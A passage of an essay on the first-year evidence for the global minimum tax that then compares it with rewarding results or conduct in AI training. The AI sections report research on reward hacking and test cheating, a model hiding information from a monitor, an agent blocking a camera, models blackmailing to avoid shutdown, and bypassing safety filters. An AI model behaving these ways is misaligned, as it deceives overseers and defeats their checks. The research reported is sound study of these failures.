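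The first year was also unusual because far fewer countries charged the tax than do now, none yet used the undertaxed profits rule, and American groups were not yet exempt.

### Investment and jobs

Contreras and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment. But companies plan factories years ahead, and most of the projects they were building in 2024 must have begun before the tax took effect. The data also describe whole corporate groups, so moving a planned plant from Hungary to Poland would not change a group's total investment. The study therefore can't show whether low-tax countries lost investment to other places, as their governments feared.

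Michel calls the finding premature and argues that the damage is still to come. Michel says that recent estimates of how taxes affect investment imply a fall in investment of about 8 percent for a 1.7-point rise in the tax rate. Investment might fall by only 1 or 2 percent in the first year, and a one-year comparison could easily miss that.

Still, 8 percent is probably too high an estimate for this tax. It implies that each point of tax reduces investment by almost 5 percent, whatever kind of profit is taxed. Michel acknowledges that the carve-out grows when a group invests in physical assets, so most of the top-up falls on profit from patents and other intangible assets. The effect on factories may grow as the carve-out shrinks until 2033.

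### Which groups paid more

The average increase of 1.7 points varied widely among groups. In Michel's account of the study, effective rates rose most among groups whose home country had an income inclusion rule. The estimated increases for other groups were smaller and less certain. The effect on American groups was also smaller, and leaving them out of the sample raised the overall estimate. The OECD suggests that American groups were less affected partly because they already paid an American minimum tax on their foreign profits, and partly because of a temporary safe harbour.

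Michel concludes that the OECD's system was probably unnecessary. Each country could have introduced a minimum tax on its own multinationals, as the United States did, and achieved much the same increase. Michel also thinks exempting American groups has not weakened the tax much, since they contributed less to the increase.

The first-year results suggest that the parent country's charge accounted for much of the tax's effect, which fits Cui's doubts about the backstop. But no country was using the backstop in 2024, so the results can't show that it is useless, and they provide little evidence of how much the American exemption weakens the tax. Without the exemption, American groups would have faced the backstop in more than 30 countries in 2026.

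Most of the parent countries introduced the charge together, under an EU directive or alongside other large economies, and might not have done so alone.

### Why the revenue forecasts fell

The OECD has changed its revenue forecast several times. According to Michel, its estimate was about 4 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue in 2020, for both pillars together, then 9 percent in 2023 for the minimum tax alone, and 6.5 to 8.1 percent in 2024. In July 2026, alongside the study of company accounts, the OECD (2026) released a new forecast of 3.2 to 5.4 percent a year, from its model comparing the tax with a hypothetical world without it. According to EY, this forecast accounts for both the exemption for American groups and the new treatment of ordinary tax credits.

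| Estimate | Share of world corporate tax revenue | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| OECD forecast, 2023 | 9% | – |
| OECD forecast, 2024 | 6.5–8.1% | $155–192bn |
| OECD forecast, 2026 | 3.2–5.4% | $91–155bn |
| OECD estimate for 2024, from company accounts | 2.4–3.4% | $90–124bn |

The studies in the last two rows evidently use different totals for corporate tax, roughly $3.7 trillion for the accounts and $2.9 trillion for the model. That would explain why the first year's revenue is close in dollars to what the model predicts for later years, but about a third lower as a share of corporate tax. The model uses average revenues, presumably from several years in which companies paid less.

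Michel complains that the tax raised only about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023. That is correct as a share of corporate tax, but it compares the first year of a tax that few countries had adopted with a forecast for a mature system. It is fairer to compare forecasts, but those have fallen too. The midpoint of the 2026 range is about 60 percent of the midpoint of the 2024 range and less than half of the 2023 figure.

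Michel blames old data that overstated profit shifting, an assumption that nearly every country would join, and a failure to allow for exemptions. All three explanations are plausible, but the OECD's new forecast uses more recent data, a revised model and the current list of adopters, so it is hard to tell how much each change mattered.

At least one forecast from outside the OECD has held up better. In October 2023, the EU Tax Observatory expected the minimum tax to raise less than 5 percent of corporate tax revenue (Fortune, 2023). It calculated that a 15 percent minimum could have raised about $270 billion that year, but that loopholes would reduce this to $136 billion, which is within the OECD's latest range.

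The tax could succeed and still raise little top-up revenue. If every group stopped using havens, there would be no haven profit to top up, and governments elsewhere would collect more ordinary corporate tax. *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (2025), a working paper from the EU Tax Observatory, uses detailed administrative data to estimate both effects for Slovakia. Top-up taxes account for €53 million, or 45 percent, of the country's expected gain, and most of that comes from profit that companies already report in Slovakia. The other 55 percent, about €65 million, comes from the existing corporate tax. These figures are also predictions, but if they are right, counting only top-up payments would miss more than half of Slovakia's gain.

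### What compliance costs

Michel expects compliance alone to cost billions. The OECD's data include country-by-country reports covering almost 9,400 multinational groups, according to Andersen. The revenue threshold for those reports is much the same as for the minimum tax. If each group spent an average of €500,000 a year on the calculations, the total would be €4.7 billion, or about 5 percent of the estimated revenue for 2024. The €500,000 average is only an assumption, but the estimate shows that a cost in the billions is plausible.

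The revenue passes from companies to governments, but the five percent in compliance costs pays for accountants' time that produces nothing beyond the calculations. Many groups also pay these costs without owing any top-up tax, because they have to show that their tax rate is high enough in each country.

Some of the cost should fall once companies have built their systems and can use the simpler permanent tests. The first returns were due in many countries as early as 30 June 2026. Forvis Mazars' *OECD Eases GloBE Filing Concerns* (2026) reports that many companies feared government delays would make them file late and face penalties, and that the OECD responded with guidance in May. EY reports that the OECD is also testing a way to identify low-risk groups from their returns, so that tax authorities might not need to audit them.

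### Windfalls in low-tax countries

Ireland expects its 15 percent rate to raise €5 billion in 2027, about a seventh of the €35.3 billion in total corporate tax that its finance department had been projecting. In September 2026 the department signalled that receipts would far exceed that projection, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland's corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026).

The top-up is harder to see in the monthly figures. Multinationals paid an additional €1 billion in July as the new rate took effect, according to The Irish Times' *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July* (2026). In November Ireland collected €10.8 billion in corporate tax, which The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) attributes partly to the top-up and partly to strong profits at technology companies. Companies can also choose when to pay. McNally's *Corporation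 tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early* (2026) reports that early payments raised September's total and led the department to lower its near-term forecast.

The surprise has been larger in Guernsey, a Channel Island with a general corporate tax rate of zero, which introduced its top-up taxes in January 2025. Officials had once predicted £10 million to £40 million a year. In September 2026 they raised their forecast for the first three years from £120 million to about £250 million, according to Guernsey Press' *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates* (2026). They now expect £88 million for 2025, £84 million for 2026 and £79 million for 2027.

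Guernsey had not yet received this money. The new forecast draws on neighbouring Jersey, which had just collected its first payments for 2025. Charles Parkinson, who leads Guernsey's treasury, had long argued that the official figures were too low, but he warned politicians not to treat the money as "cash in our pocket", according to Guernsey Press' *Parkinson is vindicated by revised Pillar Two estimates* (2026). The government expects receipts to decline after two or three years as companies adapt.

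Much of the earlier pessimism came from a fear that companies would leave. If no companies left, the forecast would be £93 million a year, or £279 million over three years, so officials expect relocation to reduce revenue by only about a tenth. Parkinson told the *Financial Times*, in an article Speck quotes, that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were relocating.

In Bermuda, strong profits at international companies have also pushed up revenue from the new 15 percent tax on large groups. The head of the association representing these companies expects lower revenue from the tax in future (Fox 2026, *Expect leaner CIT revenues ahead, Abic chairman warns*). The number of exempted companies, which mostly do business outside Bermuda, fell below 10,000 in late 2025 for the first time in at least six years (Kent 2026, *Exempt company numbers drop as tax kicks in*). The drop is weak evidence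 that business is leaving, because a group can close several empty subsidiaries without moving any profit.

Andrew Leahey, a law professor whose Bloomberg Tax column Speck also quotes, calls the windfalls a good sign. He argues that the tax can succeed even if havens survive and earn more, as long as multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profit. Speck asks whether the tax might instead lead countries to compete for multinationals again, through regulation and tax incentives.

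The windfalls fit Leahey's first condition, since companies in Guernsey are about to pay tax on profit that was previously untaxed. But the money goes to Guernsey, so if a group moved the profit there from Germany or Kenya, neither country recovers the tax it lost.

### Whether profit has moved back

The OECD's model predicts that the minimum tax will reduce profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6 percent, compared with around half in its 2024 forecast. It also predicts that differences between countries' effective tax rates will narrow by 19 to 25 percent, compared with around 30 percent in the earlier forecast. Effective rates are predicted to rise by 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points in the average country and by 5.5 to 6.9 points in investment hubs. World Commerce Review's *How the GMT changes the taxation of MNEs* defines hubs as places where foreign direct investment exceeds 150 percent of annual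 economic output.

These are predictions about how groups will respond to new incentives, and the OECD notes that the effects may take time. The company accounts can't confirm them yet, because a higher worldwide tax rate could have two explanations.

Suppose a group makes €80 million in a country that taxes profit at 25 percent and €20 million in a haven with no tax. It pays €20 million, or 20 percent of its total profit. If it moves €6.8 million of the haven profit back to the high-tax country, it pays another €1.7 million, and its rate rises to 21.7 percent. If it instead leaves all its profit where it is and pays a 15 percent top-up tax on €11.3 million of the haven profit, its rate also rises to 21.7 percent, even though it has not reduced its profit shifting.

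Receipts in low-tax countries suggest that much profit has stayed there. To collect £88 million at a rate of no more than 15 percent, Guernsey needs at least £587 million of profit above the carve-out. Ireland's long-term forecast of about €3 billion a year also suggests that profit has stayed. A company that already pays 12.5 percent owes a top-up of 2.5 percent, so €3 billion would require around €120 billion of such profit, even without a carve-out. Some of the profit in low-tax countries comes from real business, such as insurance in Bermuda or drug factories in Ireland, and was never shifted.

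Groups also have good reasons to wait before they reorganise. Moving a patent can trigger tax in the country it leaves, and the rules on American groups changed only this year. John Vella said in the same *Financial Times* article that companies would want to see "how the rules bed in".

In June 2026, OECD official Pierce O'Reilly said it was too soon to tell whether countries could scale back their older rules against profit shifting (Bloomberg Tax, *OECD Says Earlier Profit-Shifting Standards Should Stay for Now*, 2026).

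The tax has very probably made profit shifting less rewarding for the groups it reaches, and those groups are paying more tax. It is still unknown whether they are shifting less profit, but country-by-country reports for 2024 and later should help settle this.

### Whether countries still undercut one another

The long decline in statutory tax rates seems to have stopped around the time of the 2021 agreement. Koch and colleagues calculated average rates for several groups of countries and included local taxes on profit, such as Germany's trade tax.

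| Average statutory rate | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 countries | 31.52% | 26.99% | 29.06% |
| OECD countries | 24.72% | 23.33% | 24.15% |
| Other countries | 22.90% | 21.99% | 22.12% |
| Tax havens | 13.49% | 13.27% | 14.62% |

Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates account for most of the rise among tax havens. Bermuda went from 0 to 15 percent, though only for large groups, and the United Arab Emirates went from 0 to 9 percent. Koch and colleagues count only 22 havens, so these two changes add about 1.1 points to the average, out of a total rise of 1.35.

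The same is true of the 33 tax systems that had rates below 15 percent in 2021. Their average rate rose from 5.85 to 7.47 percent. Among the 16 with annual output above $10 billion, it rose only from 8.50 to 9.06 percent, and the United Arab Emirates accounts for almost all of the increase. Ireland, Hungary, Bulgaria and Qatar did not change their rates. Among the 17 smaller ones, the average rose from 3.35 to 5.97 percent, almost entirely because of Bermuda, the Maldives, Montenegro and Gibraltar. Nine small jurisdictions kept a rate of zero throughout.

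Statutory rates can also be misleading. Malta's has been 35 percent for years, but shareholders can reclaim up to six-sevenths of the tax, which leaves as little as 5 percent. In September 2025 Malta began letting companies choose a final tax of 15 percent with no refund. This could triple what some companies pay without changing the statutory rate.

Koch and colleagues warn against crediting the minimum tax with the whole change in trend. Governments had large bills to pay after the pandemic, and other economic developments may also have influenced their decisions. The cause is harder to identify because governments agreed on the tax in 2021 but the first of them didn't charge it until 2024.

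Few countries with rates moderately above 15 percent have cut them towards the minimum. Of the 67 tax systems with rates from 15 to just under 25 percent in 2021, 13 had raised them by 2025 and three had cut them. Cuts were more common among the 111 systems with rates of 25 percent or more, where 19 cut their rates and five raised them, although a 15 percent floor gives these countries little reason to do either.

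Governments have also mostly kept their patent boxes. In 2024, 21 of the 38 OECD countries still had special rates or exemptions for particular kinds of income, mostly from patents. But 2024 was only the tax's first year, so some governments may not have decided what to do yet.

The minimum tax may have helped stop the fall in statutory rates, but countries still compete for companies. Much of that competition has moved to refundable credits and other spending. Guernsey's leaders, for example, plan to put some of the new revenue into an Economic Growth Fund meant to keep the island attractive to business. They intend to increase the fund once they know how much the top-up taxes have raised.

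## Specifying results instead of conduct for AI systems

The global minimum tax sets a minimum result and leaves companies mostly free in how they reach it. People who build AI systems also have to choose whether to specify results or conduct, because they can't write out everything a system should do. They train it instead, often by reinforcement learning. The system tries something, a person or a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

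Suppose several teams in a company share a disk, and the company wants an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to free up space. The company could reward a result, with one point for each gigabyte freed. It could forbid listed actions, such as deleting anything in the accounts folder. It could limit a measured result, letting the agent delete anything as long as the teams lose no more than a certain number of files they need. Or it could judge the steps, by having a person or another AI system check each command.

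If the company specifies results, it doesn't have to foresee every mistake. A rule about the accounts folder doesn't protect a folder that somebody creates next week, but a limit on lost files covers both. The agent may also find a way to save space that nobody at the company had thought of.

The main advantage of judging conduct is that a reviewer can stop a bad deletion before it happens, while a count of lost files rises only after a file is gone. But the reviewer has to understand the command, which gets harder as systems become more capable.

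### Putting a limit on a cost

The mathematical version of a bounded result is constrained optimisation:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ *d*

Here *d* is a limit the designer chooses. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covers systems that make a long series of decisions under such a limit.

Suppose the agent can clean the disk in two ways. Fast cleaning frees 100 gigabytes a day and destroys an average of 0.3 needed files a day. Careful cleaning frees 60 gigabytes a day and destroys none. If the limit is an average of 0.1 files a day, the agent does best by cleaning fast one day in three and carefully on the others, which frees about 73 gigabytes a day. It uses its whole allowance because destroying fewer files would mean freeing less space.

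The designer could instead set a penalty for each lost file and have the agent maximise its reward minus the total penalty. Fast cleaning frees 40 more gigabytes than careful cleaning and loses 0.3 more files, so the two methods are equally good when the penalty is about 133 gigabytes per file. The agent always cleans fast if the penalty is lower and carefully if it is higher. A limit is often easier to choose than a penalty, since people may know how many losses they can tolerate without knowing what each file is worth.

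Somebody has to define the cost that the limit applies to. If the company counts lost files, losing a shopping list counts as much as losing five years of research data. If it counts complaints, the agent can stay within the limit by deleting files whose owners are on holiday. Because the limit applies to an average, it also allows a disaster after a long period with little harm. The optimisation takes the definition of cost as given, so a solution can satisfy the limit and still do serious harm that the definition leaves out.

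### Limiting side effects without listing them

Designers are unlikely to think of every harm in advance, so some researchers have tried to penalise any large or irreversible change a system makes to its surroundings, whatever action causes it.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base their penalty on how easily the system could still bring about other states of the world. A state that takes *N* steps to reach has a reachability of *γ* to the power *N*, where *γ* is slightly below 1. If *γ* is 0.9 and the agent archives a file that it could restore in two steps, the state with the file back in place has a reachability of 0.81. If the agent permanently erases the file, that state's reachability is zero. The penalty averages these losses in reachability over the possible states, so the agent receives a much larger penalty for erasing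 the file than for archiving it.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals and estimates how well it could achieve each of them after an action, compared with after doing nothing. With one common way of scaling, the penalty is

*λ* × (total change in attainable scores) ÷ (total attainable score after doing nothing)

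where *λ* sets how cautious the agent should be. If the agent could score 10 and 6 on two auxiliary goals after doing nothing, but 4 and 8 after some action, the changes are 6 and 2. The penalty is *λ* × 8 ÷ 16, or half of *λ*. An action that earns a reward of 1 is still worth taking if *λ* is 1, but not if *λ* is 3.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from giving itself administrator rights, which would make it better at almost any goal. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people care about. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious and effective behaviour. The experiments used gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares, so they provide fairly little evidence about an agent with access to a company's computers.

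Both penalties need a baseline to compare the agent's actions with, and a poor one can reward strange behaviour. If the baseline is the state of the disk when the agent started, any change counts against the agent, including changes other people make. The agent then has a reason to stop the teams from editing their own files.

A baseline of what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this but allows a different trick. If the disk is set to delete an old folder tonight and the agent earns points for rescuing it, the agent can collect the points and then delete the folder itself. The disk is then as it would have been without the agent, so the penalty disappears.

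The agent can't benefit from this trick if, at every step, the designer compares its action with doing nothing from then on. But this also removes the reason to repair damage. If the agent has switched off the backups, doing nothing leaves them off, so switching them on again counts as another change. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a driver does nothing on a bend, the car leaves the road, so under this penalty steering would count as a large change and crashing as no change.

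The weight *λ* is also hard to choose. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the system runs and replaces the attainable scores with any scoring function the designer chooses. These changes provide a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. They also bring the method close to constrained optimisation again, and someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

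### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

An AI system that answers questions can be rewarded for its result, the final answer, or for its conduct, the reasoning behind that answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported the first thorough comparison of the two for language models, using grade-school maths problems and a model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers).

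The researchers trained one version of the model on its own attempts that reached the right answer, even if the reasoning was flawed. They trained another to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. They then measured how often each version gave a wrong answer, and how often its right answers contained a mistake in the reasoning. Some versions also used a scorer, a second model that picked the best of 96 attempts.

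| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers, with a scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human steps, with a scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding a model for correct answers produced almost as many correct answers as teaching it the steps, and required much less text. An answer takes one to four tokens (words or pieces of words), while a worked solution takes hundreds. But the model that learned from answers more often reached the right one through bad reasoning. When asked how many face masks someone uses in two days, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer.

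The figures for reasoning are rough. People checked 200 right answers per model and didn't always agree. The 19.8 percent could be anywhere from 8 to 32 percent, and the 11.4 percent from 5 to 18, depending on whether one or both checkers had to spot a mistake.

A scorer trained only on whether final answers were right also learned to judge the steps. It agreed more often with people's judgments of the steps (85 percent) than with the correctness of the answers (77 percent), probably because recognising a sound step was easier than working out the answer. When Uesato and colleagues used such a scorer to train the model that had imitated human steps, flawed reasoning fell to 3.4 percent, about as low as with a scorer trained on steps. They warn that this may be peculiar to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. By contrast, if the reward is a customer's satisfaction, manipulating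 the customer may raise it.

They recommend rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and judging steps otherwise. A chip designer can measure a layout's area and power use, for example, but would need detailed expert knowledge to judge each step of the design. Since 2022 developers have relied heavily on outcome rewards in maths and programming, where a computer can check the result, and current models rarely fail grade-school problems. But tests are seldom a complete measure of whether a program works, so a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking: scoring well on a measure without doing what the designers wanted.

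### Approving each step before seeing the result

A system can also prepare a reward hack several steps ahead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for later rewards as well as its immediate one. Training can therefore encourage an action that is useless in itself but makes a later score easier to get.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Their method replaces the expected future rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

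ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer considers what an action might lead to, but gives approval without seeing the actual results. The system gains nothing from a plan whose benefits come later unless the overseer can see how each step helps.

In one experiment, a Google model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but far too easy. An equivalent would be testing a program that identifies prime numbers only on primes, so that a program that always answers "yes" passes. The model scored highly on its own tests and badly on a separate, unseen set. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and better on the separate ones, although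 both versions received the same points for each step.

In another experiment, the model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide each one using only the summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances did so 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same income and expenses more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

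The monitor may not have caused the hiding, though. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the tone instead. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The last experiment was a gridworld in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. An agent that pushes in one box in 10 steps earns 0.9 points, while one that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes in 30 steps earns 1.7. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box.

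MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the hidden signals came back. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that contains a list of the expected test answers.

MONA also limits performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that leading players first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this loss in performance, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still supervise by watching for bad behaviour. They warned that a developer who also trains a system against its monitor may teach it to avoid detection.

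The AI company Anthropic has since had to deal with this problem in practice. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how it paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks to build a monitor for them. The company modified the monitor so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

### How often models cheat on tests

To measure reward hacking, researchers need to know which successes are genuine. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by taking existing programming tasks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that no program can satisfy both. If the instructions ask for a program that identifies prime numbers, for example, a test might require it to classify 7 as not prime. The model was told to follow the instructions and to stop and report any faulty tests, so a model that passes must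 have disobeyed.

When a single test had been altered, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks drawn from large, realistic software projects but only 2.9 percent of the short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others left the tests alone, as instructed, but defeated their purpose by writing programs that recognised the test and gave a special answer, or by changing what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded.

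When the tests for the short problems contradicted one another, strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent. On the large projects, they cut it only from 66 to 54 percent. Letting GPT-5 hand the task to a human lowered the rate on those projects from 54 to 9 percent. The same option reduced cheating much less in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and worked well for models that mostly cheated by editing them, but it did not stop other ways of cheating. Zhong and colleagues also tried inspecting conduct by using language models to spot the cheating. These caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the large projects, which were more realistic.

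It is still hard to prevent cheating by listing its forms, even with newer models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, each with three prompts. When the prompt gave no warning, 37 percent of successes involved cheating, often by looking up a published solution. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent of attempts, but eight models still cheated their way to some successes and four cheated more than before. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test.

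Models have found new tricks as they have improved. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, when the model had to make a training program run faster, it moved the work into a function the timer didn't cover. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it.

Some of the latest models cheat much less. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison based on 25 scenarios, each repeated several times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one scenario, which closely resembles the shared disk, an agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

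A low cheating rate on one set of tests may not carry over to another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on an unfinished benchmark, compared with 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all of Fable's cheating was in two of the test environments, and it was easy to miss because the model gave false figures for what its programs did. On a separate task with a flawed scoring system, Fable exploited the flaws much as other models do.

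Developers also watch for such behaviour in real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, says that during use inside the company the model sometimes got around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task. It did so in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses that Anthropic monitored. The rate is far lower than on the benchmarks, presumably in part because benchmark designers deliberately create opportunities to cheat that most everyday requests lack.

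### Explaining the reasons

Anthropic has increasingly tried to train its Claude models on the reasons for good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a problem from the year before, when models from several companies behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the AI behaves well, improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits of other situations. Including the reasoning behind the good behaviour worked better. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that the blackmail rate fell from 22 to 15 percent when the model learned from good responses alone, and to 3 percent when the same responses included ethical deliberation.

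Training the model to advise people facing their own dilemmas also helped, although this looks quite unlike the test. Three million tokens of such advice helped as much as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. Training on advice also generalised better, probably because a model can't get better at giving advice by learning details specific to the blackmail scenario.

Another experiment suggests that examples of good conduct may not be enough, because the same examples can be consistent with more than one lesson. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents had discussed.

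*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic published in January, applies this idea to the company's main models. The company's earlier constitution was largely a list of principles. The new one explains the considerations that Claude should weigh, which Anthropic hopes will let Claude work out suitable rules and handle situations that no rule anticipated. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". The constitution still absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping anyone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

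For the shared disk, this would mean explaining that other teams rely on their files and can't always recover them. An agent that knew this might ask before deleting an unfamiliar folder, even if no rule mentioned it and nobody was counting lost files. But it is much harder to check whether an agent weighed the reasons well than whether it opened a forbidden folder. Firm prohibitions make sense where a single mistake could be catastrophic and people need to know in advance what the system will do.

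Developers still have to test whether the explanations worked, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Under the constitution, Claude is meant to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In one environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when peralice added a line telling the model it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

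Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, point to a similar problem. Researchers examining the model's internal workings found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that it took the situation for a test and that this affected a choice it made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether for better or worse.

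## Where the comparison between tax and AI holds and fails

A multinational group tries to maximise its profit after tax, and the minimum tax requires it to keep one measured rate above 15 percent. A coding agent works towards a reward or a finished task, and a company may require its programs to pass certain tests. Let *m* be the quantity the rule measures and *v* the quantity the rule-maker cares about. The agent's problem is then to

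maximise its own objective, subject to *m* ≥ limit

while the rule-maker wants *v* ≥ limit. If *m* is above the limit and *v* is below it, the agent has met the rule without delivering the result.

| | Group with a refundable credit | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own objective | Profit after tax | Reward for finishing the task |
| Limit | 15% tax | 95% of tests passed |
| Measured quantity *m* | 18.2% | 100% |
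| True quantity *v* | 10% | 60% of customers' requests handled correctly |

The first column uses the earlier example of a €10 million research credit in a country with a 20 percent tax rate. It takes *v* to be the group's tax minus the credit, as a share of its profit. A government that regards the credit as a grant would disagree and see no gap. In the second column, the agent has written a program that recognises the 100 tests and often fails on anything else. Few people would dispute that this program falls short.

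The measure can also understate the real result. A correct program may fail a faulty test, and a group may owe top-up tax because the rules ignore some tax it will eventually pay. Even an honest company or AI system then has a reason to try to improve the measured result itself.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulations resemble the reward functions used in AI training, because both define measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but leave part of their purpose unstated. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) had earlier compared reward functions with contracts. Applying these ideas to a minimum tax is an inference from the two papers, not a finding of either.

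### What happens to things the rule omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an AI system whose objective includes only some of the things people value. Because resources are limited, increasing one of these things eventually reduces another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each of these gets a score, and the total value is the sum of the four scores. No score can fall below zero, and the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. A balanced system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the designer rewards only revenue and engagement, the system raises those two scores to about 7.1 each, and the other two fall to zero. Its reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

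Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, everything its objective omits ends up at the lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted score slightly and use the freed resources to raise a score that counts. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large, including that something omitted can fall far enough.

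The theorems are about a measure that the system maximises. Under a floor, the system gains nothing by raising the measure above the required level, but much the same argument applies to the system's own objective. Suppose the system maximises advertising revenue, and a regulator requires an engagement score of at least 5. The system keeps engagement at exactly 5, raises revenue to about 8.7 and lets diversity and well-being fall to zero. The total is 13.7, compared with 10 if there were no floor and the system put everything into revenue.

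In this example the floor protects only what it covers, so the first theorem seems to carry over to anything that neither the floor nor the agent's own objective includes. But a maximised measure gives the system a new reason to sacrifice other things, while a floor mostly limits how far the system acts on a reason it already had.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a related example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. Paying teachers according to their students' test scores encourages them to neglect skills the test doesn't cover, so a fixed salary may work better. A required pass rate of 80 percent would fall between the two, because teachers would have a reason to teach to the test until their class reached 80 percent, and little reason afterwards.

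A floor can still worsen something it doesn't measure. At the 2026 carve-out rates, the group with a patent in a zero-tax country gained more by moving its factory there than it would have with no minimum tax. The rules don't measure what happens to the workers the group leaves behind.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to hold everything the objective omits constant, which penalties for side effects are meant to approximate. The other is to keep changing the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. In their example, extra resources add four times as much value to a score of 2 as to a score of 8, so a designer who sees well-being drop to 2 should start rewarding it. This second remedy works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react.

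The OECD also revises its measure as problems appear, and it has more time to do so because groups file minimum tax returns only once a year. An AI agent can take thousands of actions before anyone looks at the results.

### Harm that nobody can repair

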